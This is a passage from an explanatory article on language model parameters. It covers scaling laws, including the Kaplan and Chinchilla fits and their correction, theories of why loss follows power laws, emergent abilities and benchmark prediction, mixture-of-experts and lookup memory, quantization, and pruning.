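A hologram is a better comparison for how a network spreads information. Each small area of a holographic plate records light from many parts of the scene, so no single spot holds the left eye of a face. If a piece breaks off, the rest can still show the whole face, though less clearly or from fewer angles. Networks can behave similarly. Llama-7B lost hardly any accuracy when Yu and colleagues removed thousands of its large weights. But no small part of a holographic plate matters as much as a super weight does to a network. The comparison also leaves out computation,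 since a plate records one scene while a network calculates an answer for each new input.

*Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article by interpretability researchers, compares a network to a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but people find hard to follow. The weights correspond to the program's low-level instructions. This comparison correctly treats the weights as specifying the computation, and it suggests that patient work can uncover what they do together. However, every instruction in a compiled program has a defined meaning, such as "add these two numbers", whereas a weight is just a number to multiply by. Compiled programs also usually start as code that a person wrote, with names for its parts, while a trained network has no such original to recover.

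The most accurate comparison is with the coefficients of one very large formula. *Parameters* describes a model as the equation of a line "blown up to billions of slopes and intercepts" and says this is literal. A network computes its output with a formula, and the parameters are the constants in it.

Even in a short formula, a coefficient need not control a separate feature of the curve. The curve y = x² − 2x − 3 crosses zero at −1 and 3. Changing the last coefficient from −3 to 0 moves both crossings, to 0 and 2, because each crossing depends on all the coefficients together.

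The comparison has limits too. A network's formula needs nonlinear steps between the layers as well as slopes and intercepts. In a formula like the one above, changing the coefficients always changes the curve, but a network can compute the same function with many different sets of weights. And a formula with billions of constants is too long for anyone to understand by reading it.

It does give a reasonable first idea of what more parameters make possible. The curve of a formula of this kind with three coefficients can change direction only once, while one with ten can do so up to eight times, so it can follow a more complicated pattern. Whether it follows the right pattern depends on the values of the coefficients.

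## Why do larger models tend to perform better?

Larger language models usually predict text better than smaller ones trained the same way. Researchers have measured this improvement closely enough to forecast it before they train a model, but they agree less about its cause. A model that predicts text better also does not improve equally at every task. Classical statistics gave reasons to expect that a model with too many parameters would do worse.

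### Overfitting and double descent

Suppose an estate agent has the sale prices of ten flats. A straight line misses most of them by a little. A curve with ten coefficients can pass through all ten prices exactly, but it also reproduces the accidents of each sale, such as a seller in a hurry, and may swing wildly between the points. Its predictions for other flats can therefore be far worse than the line's, a problem called overfitting. Textbooks drew the error on new data as a U-shaped curve that falls as added parameters let the model capture real structure, then rises as they let it fit noise.

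Many large neural networks, however, fitted their training data perfectly and still did well on new data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) combined this observation and the textbook U in a single curve. As models grow, error on new data follows the U up to the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit every training example. Beyond that point the error falls a second time, so the curve is called double descent.

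In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same curve in deep networks, including image classifiers and transformers for translation. The peak was clearest when they deliberately mislabelled some of the training images. More training data moves the threshold to a larger model size, so a model that was past the peak can end up on it. For some of their transformers, 4.5 times as much data made the translations worse.

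Double descent doesn't require a neural network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates it in a linear model as well as an image classifier, and traces it back at least three decades before Belkin and colleagues. In a linear model one can calculate the curve. Take 100 training examples whose inputs are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and whose answers contain random noise, also with a variance of 1. Fit the weights by least squares, and if many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, choose the set with the smallest sum of squares. With p parameters, the noise adds this much to the average squared error on new data:

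p / (99 − p) for up to 98 parameters, and 100 / (p − 101) for 102 or more

| Parameters | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near 100 parameters, only one set of weights, or a narrow range of sets, comes close to fitting all the noisy answers, and it often includes huge weights. With 1,000 parameters, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and the one with the smallest weights overall spreads the effect of the noise thinly across many parameters.

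Suppose a model has a single training example whose p inputs all equal 1, and noise has raised its answer by 1. The smallest weights that fit the noise are 1/p each, which spreads it evenly across the parameters. On a new example whose inputs are each +1 or −1 at random, these weights cause an average squared error of p × (1/p)², or 1/p, which is 1 with one parameter and 0.01 with a hundred.

Real information can get spread too thinly in the same way, for example if the answer depends on only one input. Extra parameters are therefore harmless only when the solutions training tends to find suit the data. The current explanation also centers on which of the many exact solutions training finds, and the parameter count alone doesn't determine that. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* adds that larger models in the second descent fit the training data about as well as smaller ones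 but can be more compressible, so a model with more parameters can have a shorter description.

Double descent removes a reason to expect large language models to fail, but it does not explain why they keep improving as they grow, because most of them are far from fitting all their training text. Liu and colleagues place language models in an underfitting regime, where the text contains many more features than the model has dimensions.

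### The first scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues measured the improvement in 2020. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out the embeddings. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss closely followed a power law:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. The formula gives a loss of 2.87 for GPT-2 small, which has 85 million such parameters, and 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion. Because the formula is a power law, doubling N lowers the loss by 5 per cent and multiplying N by ten lowers it by 16 per cent, whatever the starting size.

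The researchers also worked out how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and training data. They recommended using most of it to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model would have about 5.5 times as many parameters but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The developers of GPT-3 and Gopher took a similar approach. Gopher was 60 per cent larger than GPT-3, yet both models were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

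Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute much of the disagreement to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their counts, which matters most in small models.

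Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, one of which was to fit a formula with separate terms for size and data:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- **N** is the number of parameters.
- **D** is the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict the next token of a text with certainty.
- **A** and **a** describe the loss due to the model's limited size. A sets how large this part is, and a how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
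- **B** and **b** do the same for the limited amount of data.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from one of the paper's graphs and found that the formula fitted them poorly. It also disagreed with the other two methods. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably used fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the formula again:

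| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The correction supports Hoffmann and colleagues' advice. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the best N for a given amount of compute grows as compute to the power b/(a + b). This power is 0.51 with the corrected exponents, so ten times the compute should go to 3.3 times as many parameters and 3.1 times as many tokens. The original exponents give 0.45, which would favour tokens more.

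### Gopher and Chinchilla

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and almost five times as many tokens. The corrected formula predicts these losses:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by the rule of thumb | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
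| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Size term, A/Nᵃ | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Data term, B/Dᵇ | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Gopher's extra parameters lower its size term by 0.031, but its shortage of tokens raises its data term by 0.057, so Chinchilla, the smaller model, has the lower predicted loss. Chinchilla also used slightly more compute, but with 1.2 trillion tokens, which would match Gopher's compute exactly, its predicted loss would still be lower, at 1.978. The original constants give the same ranking but more than double the gap, with predicted losses of 1.993 for Gopher and 1.937 for Chinchilla. In practice, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher.

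The formula also shows how unbalanced Gopher was. A compute budget is best divided when a × the size term equals b × the data term, because shifting a little compute between model size and data then gains nothing. Both products are 0.028 for Chinchilla, but for Gopher they are 0.018 and 0.048, so a little more compute would have lowered Gopher's loss far more if used to train on extra text than to enlarge the model.

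Adding parameters without adding data soon brings little improvement. Doubling Chinchilla to 140 billion parameters with the same data would reduce the size term by 21 per cent, from 0.0815 to 0.0640, but the total loss would fall by less than 1 per cent, to 1.956. Even with unlimited parameters, the loss could not go below 1.892 on that amount of text. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the general rule that halving a term requires multiplying the resource by 2^(1/exponent). For the size term, that means about 7.3 times as many parameters.

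Small percentage reductions in loss can still matter, because the loss is an average over every token in the text. Suppose the answers to arithmetic problems make up one token in 100,000. If a model went from hopeless to nearly perfect on them, with the loss on those tokens falling from 5 to 0.1, its average loss would fall by only about 0.00005.

Developers still use such formulas to plan training runs. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extrapolate it to the large model they intend to build. Zhao and Ren recommend leaving some of the small models out of the fit to check whether the curve predicts their results. Forecasts become less certain the further they extend beyond the small models, and a change of data or training method can alter the curve. The power law also holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With very little data, a model does no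 better than guessing, and with a great deal, the loss levels off near its minimum.

Many developers train a smaller model for longer than the formula for dividing compute recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Why a power law?

The Chinchilla formula describes how loss falls without explaining why it falls at that rate. One family of explanations starts from the fact that some things in language are much more common than others. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, treat language as a list of patterns, ranked from most to least common, which a model learns in that order. The frequency of the pattern at rank k is proportional to 1/kᶻ, where z is greater than 1. Once a model has learned the first K patterns, its avoidable loss is the combined frequency of the rest. If z = 2, for example, the patterns after the first ten make up about 5.8 per cent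 of all occurrences, and those after the first hundred make up about 0.6 per cent.

In general, what remains shrinks as a power law, in proportion to 1/K^(z−1). Zou and colleagues assume that the number of patterns a model can learn grows as Nᵍ, with g at most 1, which gives a size exponent of g(z − 1). For data, they calculate the probability that a pattern never appears in the training text and get an exponent of (z − 1)/z. This exponent stays the same if a model must see a pattern several times before learning it. On this account, returns diminish because each new pattern is rarer than the last, and models learn rarely mentioned facts late.

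The theory fits the measured exponents, but it would fit many others too. The corrected Chinchilla exponents correspond to z = 1.58 and g = 0.60, and the original, mistaken ones correspond to z = 1.39 and g = 0.87. Zou and colleagues allow both combinations, so neither match is much of a test. A stronger test would measure z and g independently and then predict the exponents. Zou and colleagues also argue that Kaplan and Hoffmann disagree because the loss depends mainly on whichever resource is scarcest, and their recommendations are best under different shortages.

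Another explanation is that larger models represent the data at a finer resolution. Suppose the estate agent divides a city map into squares and learns one average price for each. If prices change gradually from street to street, squares half as wide roughly halve the error, but the agent needs four times as many. With three independent properties instead of two, the agent would need eight times as many cells, and with ten properties 1,024 times as many. Zhao and Ren express this as a limit on the error:

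error ≤ constant × N^(−s/d)

Here d is the number of independent ways the inputs vary, and s measures how smoothly the right answer changes with them. In this simple version, every parameter contributes fully to the resolution and serves only one region. For the kind of loss that language models use, the exponent can be twice as large, provided the model never gives any answer a probability too close to zero.

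If s is 1 and this doubling applies, a size exponent of 0.35 implies that d is about 6, which seems very low for language. d could be higher if the right answer changes more smoothly or if the network reuses parameters across many regions, as deep networks can. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the error, so a network may do better.

Liu and colleagues propose that larger models perform better partly because features in superposition interfere less with each other. In their theory, feature directions are roughly random, so the average squared overlap between two of them in m dimensions is 1/m. Doubling a model's width therefore halves the interference, and they expect the part of the loss caused by interference to halve as well.

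They first tested this on small networks that had to compress up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled how much superposition the networks used by changing the weight decay. With little superposition, a network represented the common features and ignored the rest, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss was close to a power law with an exponent near 1, even when the feature frequencies followed quite different curves. The exponent rose above 1 only when a few features were much more common than the others.

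The researchers then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The size-dependent part of the loss was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. In the Chinchilla family, parameter counts grow roughly as width to the power 2.52, so the researchers converted its size exponent of 0.35 to a width exponent of 0.88. If the width exponent were exactly 1, doubling the parameters would remove 24 per cent of the size-dependent part of the loss, compared with 21 per cent in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

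This account makes a more specific prediction than the other two, since its exponent comes from geometry rather than from an adjustable constant. It also leaves more out, including how loss falls with data. Wider models usually have more layers too, so some of the improvement it attributes to width may come from depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that depth may matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers.

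Shi and colleagues caution that the measurements, taken only at each model's last step, do not show what drives the loss in the network as a whole. A matching exponent is weak evidence because different mechanisms can produce the same one. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which loss also falls as one over width, because many parameters perform the same task with independent errors that partly average out. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the frequencies of the features.

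The explanations are compatible. Rare patterns could limit what a model learns from its data, while interference limits how accurately it represents what it has learned. No experiment has measured how much each contributes to the loss of a large language model.

### From lower loss to better answers

Users care about whether a model can write a working program or add two numbers, and such scores often change less evenly than the loss. Part of the reason is the way tests count success. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, every one of them has to be right, and errors are independent:

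| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test requires every token of a long answer to be correct, a model that raises its accuracy per token from 50 to 80 per cent will still fail nearly every time. A similar improvement after that takes it most of the way to a good score. A test that gave marks for each correct token would show gradual progress.

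Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in smaller models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. In one of their examples, accuracy on modular arithmetic began to rise only in models trained with more than about 10²² FLOP. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps result from the scoring method and disappear under a measure that gives partial credit. Their argument means that a jump in a score is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The jump can still matter to users, since a program with one wrong token may not run at all.

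Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right by guessing. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate, c:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−slope × (ln N − midpoint)))

On a test with four options per question, a slope of 2 and a midpoint at 7 billion parameters, a model with 700 million parameters would score 26 per cent, barely above chance. The score would be 63 per cent at 7 billion parameters and 99 per cent at 70 billion. Scores on tests with different midpoints start to rise at different model sizes, even if every underlying curve is smooth.

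Kearns found this pattern in public leaderboard results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks chosen because earlier models did worse on them than the average human rater. A statistical analysis grouped tasks that tended to improve together. Counting objects and parsing simple formulas improved at the smallest model sizes. Detecting sarcasm and judging causes improved at larger sizes, and tracking shuffled objects improved mostly in the largest models. The groups describe correlations among scores, and Kearns warns against reading them as causes.

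Within a model family, some abilities barely improve with size, even as loss falls. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, tested how many assignments a model can keep apart within a prompt. Each prompt listed several people and the task given to each, followed by distracting text, and the model had to recall one person's task. The researchers recorded the shortest list at which accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy with a single assignment.

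| Family | Model sizes | Lengths at which recall failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion | 3, 10, 24, 16 |

The largest Pythia model has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest in the table but did hardly any better on the test. It did improve at another task, predicting the last word of a passage. Zhao and Ren's plots of that task show small Pythia models levelling off as training continues, while the 12-billion-parameter model keeps getting better. In the Qwen2.5 family, size helped a lot but not consistently. The 3-billion-parameter model reached the highest value the test could record, but the 7-billion-parameter model did not.

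Across several families, the link between size and recall was clearer. In more detailed tests of 11 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, the number of assignments at which recall had fallen halfway to chance grew as N^0.82, where N is the parameter count, so doubling the parameters raised it by about 77 per cent. The fit explained 73 per cent of the variation, but it doesn't show whether newer training methods matter more than size. Among all the models the researchers tested, including larger ones, recall typically failed at 16 assignments in newer models and at 3 in older ones. Among the small models, this difference was no longer detectable after the researchers accounted for size, but only three of the small models were newer ones.

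### How well size predicts scores across families

Scaling laws are based on comparisons of models that differ only in size, data or compute. The models on a leaderboard also differ in architecture, in the quality of their training text and in what their developers did after the main training. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of the parameter count and calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the curve explains. R² ranged from 0.12, for a puzzle about who is lying, to 0.52, for a task about humorous changes to names.

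Averaging over many tests should remove some of the noise in individual scores. Kearns therefore combined the scores into principal components, weighted sums that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for at least 73 per cent of the variation in every run. In one typical run, parameter count explained only 53 per cent of the variation in this component (R² = 0.528).

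Kearns stresses that the analysis produced a main component that tracks model size, even though it received only test scores. He regards this component as largely a stand-in for size and argues that analyses of ability should separate it from size. Size is the strongest single influence in these data, but two models of the same size can still differ greatly.

Earlier studies that Kearns reviews found a similar or weaker link. Burnell and colleagues (2023) reported a correlation of 0.70 (an R² of 0.49) between the logarithm of parameter count and the most important of three abilities they identified in 29 models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that size explained 25 per cent of the variation in a general ability score across 591 models. They started with 3,862 models from an earlier version of the leaderboard and removed most of them, partly because many were redundant. Kearns kept every model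 with complete results, so his sample of 4,395 probably contains many near-copies and provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

A model's scores on other tests predict its performance better than its size does. For each of 19 tasks, Kearns fitted prediction methods to the lower scores and used them to predict the top fifth. Predictions from parameter count alone had about three times the average squared error of predictions from ability estimates based on the other 18 tasks, and they were worse on every task.

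One method that Kearns compares, from Ruan and colleagues (2024), accounts for these differences by converting training compute to ability separately for each model family. They assume that scale has a regular effect within a family, but that the starting point and the rate of improvement depend on how the developers built and trained its models.

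## Do all of a model's parameters count equally?

The first scaling laws describe dense models, which use nearly all their parameters for every token. For such models, it makes sense to treat parameters as interchangeable when comparing sizes. Many newer models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, and some fetch parameters from a table instead of multiplying by them. Two models with the same parameter count can also differ in how precisely they store each parameter.

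### How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its parameters

Each layer of a dense transformer has one feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it, in most or all layers, with many feed-forward networks called experts, plus a small matrix called the router. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual procedure, which each of these layers repeats for every token:

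1. The layer multiplies the token's vector by the router matrix, which gives one score for each expert.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts their scores into shares that add up to one. An expert with score s gets eˢ divided by the sum of these values over the chosen experts.
4. Only the chosen experts process the vector. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its share and adds up the results.

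Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2. The first two experts get shares of 0.73 and 0.27. If their outputs for one entry of the vector are 10 and 20, the layer's output for that entry is 12.7. The other two experts do no calculation for this token, but they may run for the next one.

Training sets the router's weights together with all the others, so nobody decides in advance which expert handles which kind of text. Developers usually add a term to the loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts, because otherwise the router can send most tokens to the same few.

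The total parameter count covers all the experts, while the active count covers only the parameters used for one token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives 1.05 trillion total and 52 billion active parameters for the company's largest open-weight model, so it uses just under 5 per cent of its parameters per token. Gerke's *Large 4* reported about 49 billion active parameters for the preview version.

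According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model chooses four of 128 experts for each token and also has one shared expert that processes every token. The 124 experts not chosen account for the 998 billion difference between the total and active parameter counts, so each expert has about 8 billion parameters across all layers, and the four chosen experts have about 32 billion. The other roughly 20 billion active parameters belong to the parts that every token uses, such as attention and the shared expert.

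### What total and active parameters determine

The total parameter count determines how much memory a model needs, because the next token may use any of the experts. At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would need 2,100 gigabytes. The active count determines most of the computation. At two operations per weight, the forward pass takes about 104 billion operations per token, compared with 2.1 trillion for a dense model of the same total size. The rule of thumb for training compute also has to use the active count, or its estimate for this model would be about 20 times too high.

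Parameters that are inactive for most tokens still improve a model. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same 262 billion tokens. Both had 3.8 billion active parameters, but the dense model had 4.1 billion in total and the mixture-of-experts model had 26.7 billion. The larger total raised the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 33.0 to 48.8 per cent, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 35.5 to 58.4 per cent.

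Adding experts can eventually make a model worse at some tasks, however. Nakamura and colleagues trained many 16-layer models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and between 2 and 16 of them active. When they added experts but kept the number of active ones fixed, training loss kept falling, and scores kept rising on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. On GSM8K and a harder variant, scores rose at first but could then fall, even as training loss improved. They found a similar pattern on two programming tests with models trained mostly on Python code. At larger active sizes, models with fewer inactive experts wrote better programs.

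Maths scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, which for 125 billion tokens means a total of roughly 6 billion parameters. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that adding experts beyond this point leaves each one with too little training. If two experts are active per token, each expert in a model with 8 processes a quarter of the tokens on average, or about 31 billion, while each expert in a model with 256 processes about 1 billion. On this account, the extra experts still provide room to store facts, but reasoning needs more training per parameter.

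Models also reasoned better with more active parameters. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at maths. Further training on maths problems raised scores, as did taking the most common of 128 answers, but neither removed the decline at high total parameter counts.

These results do not set a general limit on the number of experts, because the amount of training text was fixed. The researchers expect that more text could make a larger total parameter count worthwhile for reasoning too. Cheng and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model was far better at maths than the dense model, even though it had only about 10 training tokens per total parameter. It might have been better still with fewer experts, but this comparison did not test that.

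### Parameters that a model looks up

Experts cost computation when they are active, because the model multiplies by their weights. A table costs much less to use. To read a token, GPT-2 small fetches one row of 768 numbers from its embedding table, whatever the table's size. Adding rows would increase the parameter count without slowing down this step. (GPT-2 also multiplies by the whole table when it predicts the next token, so in its case the larger table would still slow the model down at the end.)

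Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, used this idea to build a memory called Engram, which looks up short sequences of tokens, such as "Alexander the Great", in a separate table. Engram first merges variants of a token that differ only in details such as capitalization. Then, at each position in the text, it looks up the last two tokens and the last three.

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, far too many for each to have its own row. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a sequence into a row number. Different sequences can share a row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, and joins the rows they return. Two sequences that share a row in one table are unlikely to do so in all eight.

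The fetched numbers are the same wherever a sequence occurs, even if its meaning differs. To adjust for this, the model compares them with the current token's vector and calculates a gate between 0 and 1. It multiplies the fetched numbers by the gate before adding them to the running total, so they have almost no effect when the gate is near 0.

The researchers compared models with and without this memory, all with 3.8 billion active parameters and the same training text:

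| | Experts only | Some experts replaced by memory | Larger memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Parameters in the memory | 0 | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| Loss on unseen text | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
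| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |

The first two models have the same total and active counts, so the difference comes from how they use their parameters. Surprisingly, the memory improved reasoning more than factual recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which in an ordinary model piece together names such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" from several tokens. A memory lookup does some of this work instead. The activations in layer 5 of the model with memory were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without it.

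A memory can't replace all the experts. In smaller models with fixed total and active parameter counts, the loss was lowest when the memory held 20 to 25 per cent of the inactive parameters. Moving many more parameters from the experts to the memory raised the loss.

When the researchers switched off the memory in a trained model, it kept only 29 per cent of its TriviaQA score but 81 to 93 per cent of its scores on reading-comprehension tests, where the answer is in the text. Much of its factual recall therefore depended on the memory. However, the model had never trained without the memory, so the test may exaggerate the loss.

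Lookup parameters don't have to be in the graphics processor's memory. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch rows from its cheaper main memory while the graphics processor works on an earlier layer. When Cheng and colleagues added a table of 100 billion parameters to a dense model with 8 billion, the parameter count grew more than thirteenfold, but the model generated text only 2.8 per cent more slowly. This test didn't measure whether such a large table improves the answers.

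Cheng and colleagues list other designs that add large tables, including Per-Layer Embeddings, STEM and DeepEmbed, as well as "memory layers", which select entries by comparing the current activations with stored keys. They report that an earlier method, OverEncoding, did not meaningfully improve mixture-of-experts models, so the benefit depends on how a model uses the table.

### Bits per parameter

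A parameter count doesn't say how precisely the model stores each number. Many models use 16 bits per parameter, which allows 65,536 different values. Quantization reduces the number of bits by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values. In a simple version, a group of weights shares a step size, and the file stores each weight as a whole number of steps. For example:

| Storage | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Fourth weight |
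|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | −0.41 | 0.12 | −1.05 |
| 8 bits, step 0.0083 | 0.827 | −0.413 | 0.124 | −1.05 |
| 4 bits, step 0.15 | 0.90 | −0.45 | 0.15 | −1.05 |
| Three values, step 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | −1.05 |

The errors are tiny at 8 bits. They are noticeable at 4 bits, but most weights keep roughly their original size. Ternary storage allows only three values, which rounds two of the four weights to zero. It takes about 1.58 bits per weight, the base-2 logarithm of 3.

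Real files are usually larger than their nominal precision suggests, because they also store the step sizes and often keep some sensitive parts at higher precision. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, lists file sizes for several versions of the model:

| Nominal precision | Size at exactly that precision | Actual file | Average bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 525 GB | about 610 GB | 4.6 |
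| 2 bits | 263 GB | 302–378 GB | 2.3–2.9 |
| 1 bit | 131 GB | 233 GB | 1.8 |

Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much the 1-bit and 2-bit versions lose. For a smaller model with 119 billion parameters, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* recommends the 8-bit version for the best accuracy. It warns that the 4-bit version, which is faster and uses less memory, does worse on long texts.

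To measure the cost of lower precision more systematically, researchers have added it to the Chinchilla formula. *QuEST* (2025) treats a low-precision model as if it had fewer parameters:

loss = E + A/(N × eff(P))ᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here P is the number of bits, and eff(P) is the fraction of the parameters that remain "effective" at that precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula in which the fraction approaches 1 as the number of bits grows, so extra bits eventually bring almost no benefit. If eff(P) were 0.5 for a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and training data, the corrected formula would predict a loss of 1.996 instead of 1.974, the same as for a 35-billion-parameter model trained on that data.

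A developer with limited memory can use the bits saved to store more parameters. Fourteen gigabytes can hold 7 billion parameters at 16 bits or 28 billion at 4 bits. If both models train on the same number of tokens and 16-bit parameters are fully effective, the 4-bit model has the lower predicted loss whenever eff(4) is above 0.25. However, the larger model takes more computation to train.

Studies disagree about how many bits per parameter are best. *QuEST* finds that 4 bits gives a slightly better balance of size and accuracy than 3, and a clearly better one than any higher precision. *ParetoQ* (2025), which tested models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, finds that ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit models perform about equally well for their size and often better than 4-bit ones. Accuracy dropped significantly at 1 bit. *ParetoQ* attributes its results at very low precision to better rounding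 and training methods.

Both methods include the rounding in training, so the weights can adapt to it. Their results therefore don't show how well a finished 16-bit model would perform if it were rounded to 2 bits. The best precision may also depend on the training budget, since *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that it rises with compute. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models with the same total number of bits can differ significantly in reliability, so total bits are not a complete measure of quality.

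### One parameter with unlimited precision

If precision were unlimited, a single parameter could store any dataset, because the values could be written one after another as the digits of a decimal, with more digits for longer lists. For example, 0.271845 stores the values 27, 18 and 45. Multiplying it by 100 and dropping the whole number 27 leaves 0.1845, and the first two digits after the decimal point are the second value, 18.

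Boué's *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) does this with a smooth formula that has one adjustable parameter, α:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a value in the list, and τ is the number of binary digits used for each value. Repeatedly doubling the angle shifts its binary digits to the left, just as multiplying by 100 shifts decimal digits. Because sin² repeats every half-turn, the digits already read no longer affect the result. With a suitable α, the same formula can reproduce a picture or a sound recording.

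The trick stores the data in the digits of α. A thousand values with 8 binary digits each need an α with about 8,000 binary digits, so the single parameter takes as much storage as the original list. A parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how much a model could store unless the precision is also known. The formula also captures no pattern in the data, so beyond the end of the list it produces whatever the remaining digits of α happen to encode.

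### Removing parameters after training

Developers can also reduce a model's size by pruning it, which means setting some of its weights to zero. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained small image classifiers, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to the random values they had before training, and trained the smaller networks again. Networks with 10 to 20 per cent of the original weights, and sometimes fewer, matched the full network's accuracy. When the remaining weights started from new random values instead, the smaller networks learned more slowly and were less accurate.

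The researchers compared the successful weights to winning lottery tickets because those weights happened to start with values from which training worked well. For larger networks, later researchers had to reset the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, rather than their initial values.

This suggests why a network may need parameters during training that it can lose afterwards. Suppose a task needs one neuron of a certain kind, and each neuron has a 10 per cent chance of starting with weights that training can turn into that kind. With two neurons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19 per cent, and with 20 it is 88 per cent. After training, one successful neuron is enough, but nobody could have known at the start which one to keep. Frankle and Carbin also had to train the full network before they could find the smaller one.

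Language models can lose many weights too, but it matters which ones. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2023) removed half the weights in the layers of LLaMA-7B without further training. Removing the smallest weights raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.68 to 17.29. Multiplying each weight's size by the typical size of its input, then removing the weights with the lowest products, raised perplexity only to 7.26. A small weight can matter if its input is large, as with super weights.

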